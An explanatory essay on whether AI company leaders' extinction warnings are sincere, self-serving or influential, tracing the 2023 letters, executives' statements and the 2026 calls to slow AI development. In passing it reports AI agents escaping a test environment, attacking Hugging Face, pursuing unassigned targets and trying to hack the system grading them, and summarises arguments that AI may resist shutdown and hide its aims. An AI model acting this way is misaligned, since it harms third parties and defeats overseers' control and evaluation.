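# Are the AI Industry's Warnings About Superintelligence Public Relations? The Evidence on Motives and on Elite Opinion

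## The claims, the accusation and how it could be tested

Leaders of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have warned for years that their technology may surpass humans, take control from them or kill them, while continuing to build it. Critics call the warnings a sales pitch, a bid to shape regulation, or a distraction from the harm AI already does. Others respond that the leaders mean what they say. The dispute matters because legislators, investors and voters must decide how much weight to give warnings from people who profit from the technology they warn about.

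The dispute took its present form in spring 2023, around two public texts. It flared up again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that drew more than 100 million views within days (Fortune, 2026).

### Two texts from 2023

The earlier text is an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. They asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and automate fulfilling jobs, and whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" or risk "loss of control of our civilization".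 They also wanted new regulators, audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes.

A week later Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers, including Elon Musk of Tesla, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI academics, also signed, as did three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, one of whom co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The total on the institute's website later reached 31,810. Early versions of the list need some caution, because the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that people had maliciously added false names before the launch and that not every signer agreed with the whole letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023)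 noted that executives of the major AI companies had not signed.

They did sign the later text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. Its signers declare that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put their number at more than 350. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude; Bengio; Bill Gates; a US congressman; and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google that year to speak freely about AI's dangers. Leaders of Meta, which owns Facebook, had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

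So the heads of three leading companies signed the text that asked nothing specific of them, but not the one that asked them to stop work. One would expect this of people who want the publicity of a warning without having to act on it, but also of people who fear the technology and either think a six-month pause useless or doubt that their rivals would keep to it. The signatures alone cannot show which explanation is right.

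### The vocabulary

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models; OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the usual examples. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People use the word loosely, and its meaning overlaps with that of "artificial general intelligence", which many people take to mean AI roughly as capable as a person. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the British socialist writer Richard Seymour sets a higher bar for artificial general intelligence, defining it as AI that exceeds human capacities in virtually any intellectual field.

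Human disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future to AI systems, with or without extinction. Existential risk is the broader risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The signers of the March letter wrote mainly about disempowerment and more ordinary damage, while the signers of the May statement wrote about extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that researchers who work on discrimination and other social harms also apply "existential" to dangers that threaten particular people or communities.

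A person's p(doom) is their opinion of the probability that AI will lead to existential catastrophe. Two people's figures are often estimates of different things. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 percent. Extinction within ten years is a narrower event than existential catastrophe at any date. Bristow and colleagues report that people on every side of the debate have criticised the term "p(doom)" as subjective, alarmist and unscientific.

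The reasoning behind these numbers goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Seymour gives a hostile but clear summary of it. A machine's capability and its aim are separate, so a very capable system can have a bad aim. Training may instil an aim that the designers never intended. Almost any aim then gives the system reason to avoid shutdown, resist changes to the aim and gather resources, and to hide all this until nobody can stop it. Seymour disputes the premise that such a system would have an aim. He thinks a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that researchers who speak of its goals are only describing regularities in its output.

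Leigh Phillips replied a day later in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), using the fable of the boy who cried wolf, whose moral is that wolves exist and that false alarms leave people unready for them. Phillips pointed to a recent case in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. In the fable the boy lies and the wolf still comes, so the case bears on whether the danger is real but not on the industry's motives for warning about it.

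### How a warning can pay

The suspicion is as old as the texts. In his Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI?* (31 March 2023), Brian Merchant asked why a chief executive would keep telling the public how much his own product worried him, and answered that "apocalyptic doomsaying" serves a marketing strategy. Others have since built on the charge, most persistently Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025) together. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that follows automated decision-making in Europe, made the case in April 2026. Seymour followed in September, and Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, in October. These critics and their allies differ on a good deal, but together they name four benefits to the companies.

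One claim is that the warnings make the product look powerful. Merchant argued that ordinary users try a chatbot because it sounds frightening, while corporate buyers, who matter more to revenue, sign contracts because they fear that competitors will get there first. On corporate buyers, he cited David Noble, a historian of technology, who traced much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s to managers' fear of missing out. Griffin (2023), in *The real reason companies are warning*, called the May statement "a reverse marketing campaign". Quanta Magazine (2026) made a more specific complaint, that OpenAI's published safety account of GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model but left out the human prompts and interventions behind it. Anyone can check this omission, so it is better evidence than a general remark about marketing, but it does not show why OpenAI's staff left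 the details out.

It is less clear how much fear helps to sell AI. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that people will let AI into their working and private lives only if they think it extraordinarily good, and that talk of extinction helps to persuade them. Yet when Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, the themes included entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies seem to prefer a more cheerful pitch when they pay for airtime to reach the general public.

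Investors are the other audience for claims that AI is very powerful. AI is enormously expensive to build and its business model is still speculative, so a high valuation has to rest on what the technology might become. Serazio notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and asks what could justify such sums better than a technology able to end civilisation. Seymour also links the scale of the danger to the scale of the investment. The argument is plausible, but investors could also take the same warning as a sign that lawsuits, strict laws or a ban are coming.

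Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and a leading critic of the industry, said in a Democracy Now! interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), that Musk, Altman and Amodei market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while they lobby to police themselves and so escape liability under existing law. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry, or part of one, shapes rules for its own benefit. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had voiced a similar suspicion on the day of the May statement, the Los Angeles Times reported. Facebook and other social media companies had asked for regulation and so gained a say when legislators wrote it.

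Bristow and colleagues collect several conflicting versions of this benefit. In one, frightened officials turn for advice to the only people who seem to understand the danger. In another, companies encourage burdensome rules that a large firm can afford and a small one cannot. In a third, companies call for rules on extreme future systems so that their current products escape regulation. A company with the second aim would lobby for a demanding law, while a company with the third would lobby against any law covering its current products. If a critic counts both kinds of lobbying as proof, no conduct could count against the accusation. The critic therefore has to say beforehand which kind to expect from which company.

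The last benefit is that the warnings draw attention away from present harms. Bender and Hanna's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American in 2024, lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of wages. They accused corporate labs of producing research that diverts regulators to imaginary scenarios. In May 2026, Bender summed up the manoeuvre as "look over here" in remarks to the BBC, which her university reprinted in the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) adds data centres and military uses to the list of neglected subjects. Griffin saw a subtler diversion in the comparison with pandemics, which makes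 the danger look like a natural event even though every dangerous system would result from its developers' choices.

The 2023 texts fit this pattern only in part. The organisers of the May statement wrote in their press release that society must also deal with the damage AI already does. The March letter called for liability and watermarking, and the first work it cited in support of its case was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues. Gebru still objected to the letter's premise that AI had "human-competitive intelligence", and told Merchant's readers that this claim was among the biggest harms of language models. Experiments can test whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about other harms.

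Bristow and colleagues add recruitment to the list, since work on a technology that may decide the fate of humanity sounds important and prestigious. They also observe that the media benefit, because alarming stories attract readers.

### Criti-hype and the tobacco precedent

Critics of the warnings often use the word "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined it in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was describing critics, such as academics and journalists, who take a company's inflated claims at face value, turn the promise into a threat, and so spread the belief that the technology is immensely powerful. Journalists at Vice who interviewed Vinsel admitted that they were fond of the genre themselves. In a later essay, which the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises, Vinsel complained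 that progressive scholars focus on "emerging" technologies that hardly anyone uses yet and neglect those that hurt people now.

By 2026 many writers had applied the term "criti-hype" to the companies themselves. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". This definition includes a promotional purpose, whereas Vinsel used the term for critics who had been taken in and need not have had any hidden commercial purpose. Showing that a warning exaggerates AI's power is therefore enough to establish criti-hype in Vinsel's sense, but Jones's sense also requires separate evidence of purpose.

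*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares the AI industry's warnings with earlier industries' efforts to avoid regulation. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific evidence against smoking. They decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. This kept doubt alive and held off regulation, and other industries copied the strategy. On this account, AI executives have found a new way to pursue the same end, which is to warn of a colossal future harm instead of casting doubt on present harm. The warnings make current problems look small and present the makers of the technology as the only people able to master it. Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry never tried this and always played down its dangers.

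That last observation can support the opposite conclusion. Other industries presumably avoided such talk because a company that says its product may kill everyone gives its opponents a strong argument for shutting it down. AI executives may do it anyway out of cunning, or because they believe what they say. Kayser-Bril's main evidence of duplicity is that executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 and then ignored it. This charge has some merit against Musk, whom the Los Angeles Times described as reportedly backing a rival to ChatGPT soon after signing. It does not apply to Altman, Hassabis or Amodei, who had not promised to pause.

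The tobacco comparison does help show what an incriminating document would look like. A private admission that cigarettes kill would expose a tobacco executive who cast doubt on the harm in public, while an AI executive would be exposed by a private dismissal of the danger he warns about in public.

### Belief, usefulness and effect

This debate combines three different claims. The insincerity claim is that company leaders do not believe their own warnings. The function claim is that the warnings serve the companies' interests, whether or not the speakers believe them. The effect claim is that the warnings have changed what the public or the elite think and do. Elite opinion here means the views of people with unusual influence over decisions, such as politicians, officials, executives, investors, leading academics and journalists. One form of the effect claim is the distraction claim, which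 holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms.

Few of the critics hold to the claim of insincerity when they write at length. Phillips records that Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and "a PR game" on X, yet in the Jacobin essay Seymour does not doubt the good faith of people like Coxon and Hubinger. Both were employees, which leaves more room for doubt about their superiors. Serazio says that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", which is a claim only about their function. Philip Ball wrote in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) that the industry has promoted the myth of its own genius so well that its leaders now seem to believe it. The computer scientist Cal Newport regards superintelligence as a fairy tale but thinks the labs sincerely believe in it, and he blames their "ideological commitments"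 for their recklessness. Kayser-Bril, who writes of duplicity, and Merchant, who calls Altman's worry a "schtick", come closest to accusing anyone of lying.

A person can consistently reject the forecast of extinction, accept that the people making it are sincere, and believe that their warnings do harm. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who signed the pause letter in 2023, takes this position in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He thinks that extinction by 2030 is a fantasy, that Coxon's posts shed light on what people inside the labs really believe, and that the constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse.

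A sincere warning can also benefit the person who gives it. In the reasoning Seymour describes, if the technology is coming and could kill everyone, conscientious people had better build it before unscrupulous ones do. Someone who believes this will found a company, raise as much money as possible and hurry, as would someone who only wanted to get rich. Fears of this kind helped to justify the founding of OpenAI in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. The early date counts against the idea that the company's marketing staff invented them, although they could also have helped a new laboratory attract donors and recruits.

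Investment can produce the same match between belief and interest without anyone planning it. Suppose ten founders hold different, honest opinions about how powerful AI will become, and investors give most of their money to those who expect the most powerful AI. After a few years, the people running the largest companies will sincerely hold the opinion that attracted the money. An observer who sees only the result could easily mistake it for a strategy. Bristow and colleagues extend the point to people with nothing to sell, arguing that academics and campaigners who talk about existential risk in good faith may promote corporate interests without meaning to.

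### What would count as evidence

A warning can therefore be both sincere and good for the company, so proving one does not disprove the other. The effect claim needs evidence about audiences, from surveys, experiments and the record of what politicians did. Testing motives requires cases where belief and interest would lead people to say or do different things, such as private statements and costly signals. A costly signal is an act that requires a sacrifice that an insincere person would be less likely to make, so it is better evidence of belief than words are. A chief executive gives up very little by signing one sentence about extinction, but sacrifices a great deal by abandoning a product, a contract or a legal advantage.

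A large sacrifice is stronger evidence that a leader believes the warnings than the lack of one is evidence of disbelief, because a sincere leader may refuse every sacrifice if they think worse people would then win the race. Private letters may not be candid either, if the writer hopes to recruit the reader. The function claim doesn't settle whether leaders believe the warnings, so the middle column of the table can be true together with either of the columns beside it.

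| What to look for | If leaders do not believe their warnings | If the warnings serve the company, believed or not | If leaders believe the warnings and act on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do all firms warn? | Nearly all, since any firm can use the pitch | Those that stand to gain | Only those whose leaders hold the belief |
| Do private words match public ones? | No: in private they dismiss the danger | Either way | Yes, even when no customer or investor is listening |
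| Do speakers accept costs? | Small ones, for show | Only when they expect a larger gain | Yes, including some large ones |
| Do they back binding rules? | No: they offer voluntary promises | Rules that hurt rivals more or spare current products | Yes, including rules that constrain their own firm |
| Do warnings stop when they hurt sales? | Yes | They stop or soften | No |

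## What company leaders say in public, compared across firms, years and audiences

The heads of most large technology companies have played down the danger of AI, though every company that sells AI would have a reason to talk of catastrophe if such talk helped sell it. The table compares what seven leaders said or signed in earlier years with their views in mid-September 2026 on a coordinated slowdown. Huamani (2026) collected those views for the Associated Press in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

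| Leader | Earlier position | On a coordinated slowdown, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Signed the extinction statement (2023) | Proposed it |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Signed the extinction statement (2023) | In favour |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Signed the extinction statement (2023) | In favour, though "the details need working through" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Signed the pause letter (2023) | In favour: "Dario is right" |
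| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | "Not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving (2023) | Welcomes "deliberate pacing", but not under the control of a few labs |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid (2016) | Against: each lab should see to its own safety |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AI is no different from a microwave oven (2023) | Against: the market is enough, with no new laws |

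Leaders of other big companies talk about AI more like those of Meta and Nvidia than those of Anthropic. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". When a television interviewer asked Apple's Tim Cook about extinction in June 2023, he called for regulation but did not answer the question. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in April 2024 about a "GenAI revolution" whose benefits would astound everyone, and did not mention extinction. If the theory is that frightening talk impresses shareholders, Jassy passed up an obvious chance to use it.

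### Why only some companies warn

Companies copy each other's successful sales methods, often within months. Yet more than three years after the extinction statement, Meta, Nvidia and Amazon have still not adopted such warnings. Either the warnings do not help sales much, or something other than their sales value determines which companies use them.

A critic can reply that the pitch helps only companies that sell frontier models. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, published in March 2026, describes how making AI look immensely powerful, even dangerous, would support the idea that only a few companies can build it safely. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most large models run on, gains nothing from a belief that few companies should be allowed to build AI, and it loses orders if customers slow down. On this view, Huang's calm and Amodei's alarm are equally self-interested.

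The reply explains Huang's statements better than Zuckerberg's. Meta also trains large models and has the same kind of investors to persuade. In July 2025 Zuckerberg announced that superintelligence was "now in sight" and promised everyone a personal superintelligence that would help them reach their own goals. He was claiming as much power for the technology as Altman does, without the danger. A defender of the theory could answer that Meta gave away its models' weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) for years, and that talk of catastrophe would have made a ban on doing so more likely. That may well be true, but if we have to add a new reason for each company, the theory predicts very little.

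Huang, too, has shown that a company can promote AI as powerful without warning that it is dangerous. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) mentions that he described OpenAI's Astra model as artificial general intelligence (AGI), as OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had. If investors pay for powerful technology, promoting it this way is safer than warning about its dangers.

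A better test compares people inside the same company, because they share its commercial interest. In June 2023 Nadella told Wired that he was not worried about AGI "showing up, or showing up fast". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had signed the extinction statement a few weeks earlier. At Google, Hassabis signed it, while Sundar Pichai, who runs the parent company, went no further than telling CBS that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. These differences are easier to explain by each man's beliefs than by his company's commercial interest. The companies' histories also fit this explanation. OpenAI's founders said that they wanted to reduce the danger from advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it reckless, whereas Meta, Amazon and Nvidia were large businesses before their leaders had to take a view on the danger.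 Musk had been warning about AI for years when he founded xAI in 2023, so he cannot have started warning in order to sell its models.

Microsoft's public position has also changed. By September 2026 Nadella was writing that AI not "under human control" is "not worth pursuing", and he liked the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the labs. He added that a "handful of entities" must not control the process. That principle is reasonable, and one would also expect it from a company that does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with the aim of safety but complained that Anthropic treats its model Claude too much like a person, which he thinks makes the risks worse.

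The range of opinion among company leaders therefore counts against the simplest form of the insincerity claim, which treats frightening talk as a sales trick that any company could use. It counts much less against the function claim, because the leaders who warn most would also gain most from a reputation for being careful.

### Altman: alarm, reassurance and a new product goal

Altman has changed his tone several times. In January 2023 he told an interviewer that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us". In May he told US senators that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong", and two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. That autumn, shortly before OpenAI's board briefly dismissed him, he said "I actually don’t think we’re all going to go extinct" and predicted the best world ever.

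The reassurance lasted about two years. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away, and he spelled out only one drawback, disruption to jobs. A Fox News interviewer later asked him about AI that makes its own decisions and tells humans they are no longer in charge. He answered, "It doesn’t seem to me to be where things are heading". He compared AI to the internet and to society, which already hold more knowledge than any individual and which people have learned to live with.

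During the same period, OpenAI made building superintelligence a goal. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the company was turning its aim towards superintelligence "in the true sense of the word", and in June 2025 that OpenAI was before anything else "a superintelligence research company". Ten years earlier, he had described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He uses such terms loosely. In September 2026, Fortune's interviewer defined AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically viable work. Altman agreed, then said that people get "too hung up" on definitions.

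Altman may have sounded calmer in these years because ChatGPT mostly did what its users asked, which could have reassured someone who had feared a disobedient machine. He may also have been acting in OpenAI's interest, since it had grown into a large business with regulators to placate and no longer needed fear to attract money or staff. The change supports the suspicion that Altman says what suits him, but it counts against the theory that alarm is good for business, because he dropped the alarm while OpenAI was raising record sums.

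### Amodei: a steady estimate and a shifting emphasis

Amodei's stated odds have changed little. On a podcast in October 2023, he gave a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. In September 2025, he gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Neither outcome is the same as extinction, and he has not defined either precisely enough to show whether the second figure is an increase.

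Amodei's choice of subject has changed more. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his roughly 14,000-word essay from October 2024, described how AI might end diseases and poverty. He wrote it partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". He prefers the term "powerful AI" to "superintelligence" and pictures it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate, working together at machine speed.

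In *The Adolescence of Technology*, the companion piece published in January 2026, Amodei (2026) warned that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and doubted that its institutions were mature enough to use it. He also told readers to avoid "doomerism", and complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the "least sensible voices" on AI risk had risen to the top, often through sensational social media accounts. Quartz read the essay as "a positioning statement" as well as a threat assessment. "Positioning" seems fair, because the essay presents Amodei as more worried than the optimists and more sober than the alarmists. In June 2026 he went further, writing that "the risks are clearly here" and that rules requiring companies only to disclose information were therefore no longer enough.

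Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself*, published the same month, provoked the sharpest attack on this style of communication. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport (2026) called the style "doom trolling" and compared it to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this as long as "less cautious" carmakers existed. He argued that if the labs believe their products may cause widespread harm, they must stop at once and try to make everyone else stop, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for the benefit of a few shareholders.

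The first half of the dilemma is the weak point. A driver is safer if Ford withdraws its trucks, whatever other carmakers do, but an AI leader who expects less careful rivals to win the race otherwise can believe the warning and keep building. This does not fully excuse the labs, because such a leader should still want a rule that slows every lab at once and should accept some sacrifice to get it.

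### The calls to slow down, September to November 2026

Amodei asked for such a rule on 12 September 2026, a few days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace", and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had given them, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading their work. Amodei acknowledged that the agents had done little damage, but he worried that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do a great deal.

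He proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, especially China.

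Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. He said the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so a lab would not have known what to do with the extra time. Studying their alignment, or whether they behave as people intend, was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Today's models are worth studying, he argued, because they misbehave in instructive ways. The argument is coherent, and it is consistent with his signing a statement about extinction in the same year that he declined to stop work. But he made it three years later, so it is only weak evidence of what he thought in 2023.

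Altman replied on X the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in *Pacing the frontier*, Reece, 2026). He added that OpenAI had been discussing the matter for weeks and would also admit evaluators. His claim about timing has some support, since *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) had reported on 6 September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted the whole industry to slow down. On the day Pachocki said so, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human. After Musk joined in, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) counted three chief executives publicly calling for a global slowdown.

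None of the three offered to stop. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Altman said that progress would remain rapid "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that the slowdown would be well worth it. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also warned against leaving AI in the hands of a few.

A few days later, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made one of the best cases for the function claim. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei means what he writes, and says the same "simply cannot be said" of Altman or Musk. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that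 Anthropic will revise any part that gets in its way.

Karpf's best point is about the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Bank supervisors have power because a government sends them and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic can withdraw its invitation to the evaluators. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators, and argues that one who earns a fifth as much as the people at the next desk for the same work will eventually apply for a job there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

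Anthropic had earlier indicated how much it would give up on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) recalls the company's view that a pause by one lab would only "change who the front-runner is". Amodei likewise promised in his essay that coordinated pacing would win time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A plan under which nobody loses ground to a rival is sensible, but a company risks little by proposing it, so the proposal is weak evidence of what the company believes.

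On 30 November Anthropic accepted delays that its rivals had not agreed to share. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei gave security and alignment as the main reasons. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei had earlier called for 60 days and admitted that 14 was much shorter. These measures go further than public statements, and six weeks is a real loss in a race this fast if the run would otherwise have started on time. An outsider cannot know whether it would have, but an evaluator based at Anthropic could find out, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that such evaluators have begun work.

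That second essay proposed principles for a law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable". Some readers thought this far too mild. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the US should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because making the risk very small would take many years rather than one or two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is frustrated that Amodei opens every essay with AI's great potential and asserts without argument that all will be well if everyone does their job. Both want Amodei to express more alarm, which suggests that any exaggeration of the danger to sell Claude is restrained.

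OpenAI published its own statement the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman wrote on X that the limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. According to Landymore, he also said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. By November 2026, then, OpenAI wanted to limit the technology it had existed to build in June 2025. The promise will be meaningful only once there is an agreed way to compare a model's capabilities with people's, and someone outside OpenAI to apply it.

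### Audience, money or events

These changes of tone might depend on the audience. Axios argues that a message that works on investors and large business customers is "a scary pitch to consumers". It cites an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which 26 percent viewed AI positively, a worse result than for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Several AI chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election and did not know how to sound more hopeful. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, attributed the gloomy talk to fundraising, self-justification and some ego. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives see the warnings as an expression of real concern.

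The dated statements fit the audience theory only loosely. Altman was alarming in front of senators and soothing on Fox News, which fits the theory, but he was just as soothing in essays that investors and engineers read closely. Amodei publishes his essays to everyone at once, so he cannot frighten investors without frightening voters too. Axios also reports that executives privately worry their statements will fuel a movement against their own industry. If they expect this and continue anyway, they are either badly advised or not speaking mainly to please the public.

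Fundraising explains less of the leaders' changes in tone than one might expect. Altman published an optimistic essay in September 2024, days before OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion funding round, and Amodei published his own in October, while Anthropic was also seeking money. But Amodei's dark essay of January 2026 also preceded a funding round, in which Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion that February. Investors therefore provided money after both optimistic and gloomy essays. These companies are nearly always raising money, so almost any statement they make will fall close to a funding round, and the timing alone proves nothing. When Altman backed the slowdown in September 2026, he was not promoting an imminent share sale, since he also indicated that OpenAI was unlikely to go public that year, according to IANS's *Sam Altman backs call for slower AI development,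 rules out OpenAI IPO* (2026).

Events in the laboratories best explain what company leaders said in autumn 2026. The agents broke out in July, and Altman told Fortune that this was OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. OpenAI disclosed in August that it had paused training for two weeks, and according to Landymore it paused again in September after a model escaped its test environment. Pachocki's appeal and Amodei's essay followed. Coxon's widely read resignation made it harder for both companies to stay silent, but it came after the August pause, so it cannot have caused it.

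Even so, companies can benefit from a real event. A call for the entire industry to slow down made OpenAI's accident a problem for every lab, and it gave Anthropic a chance to look careful at a rival's expense. Amodei did not take that chance. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and that every lab should act as if the accident had been its own. Events also explain the alarm of 2026 better than the calm of 2024. No lab had learned by then how to control a superintelligence, and the growth of the business is at least as likely a cause of the calm.

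### Checking the warnings against what happened

Whether the speakers were right is a separate question from what motivated them. On two occasions, a company has attracted wide attention by withholding a language model that it considered dangerous.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue text in fluent English. Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its authors. The company released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, answered that there was no evidence that the model could do such things and that the decision was the "opposite of open". Others noted how much publicity the model got because OpenAI withheld the full version. Two recent Brown University graduates built a copy that August, and in November OpenAI released the full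 model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, though later models did acquire the abilities OpenAI was worried about. OpenAI had also hedged the warning, describing its decision as an experiment in how a field might handle potentially harmful releases. The episode probably did the company no commercial harm. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and received a billion dollars from Microsoft in July, but nobody has shown that the publicity over GPT-2 helped bring in the money.

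Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but held back a general release because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It gave the model first to people who defend computer systems. Sceptics could point to a financial reason for the delay, since Anthropic had also said that the model was very expensive to run and that it wanted to make it much more efficient before releasing it generally. If Anthropic could not yet afford to sell the model widely, it lost little by calling it too dangerous to release.

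This time there was an independent measurement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simulated company networks, and in April Mythos became the first model to defeat its small, weakly defended one. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the institute reported that two OpenAI models had since broken into its hardest network in every completed run. These results show that the ability Anthropic described was real, but not what would happen to a well-guarded bank, because the tests had no active defenders and the OpenAI models ran with their safeguards off. No test of Mythos can show whether caution or cost kept it off the market.

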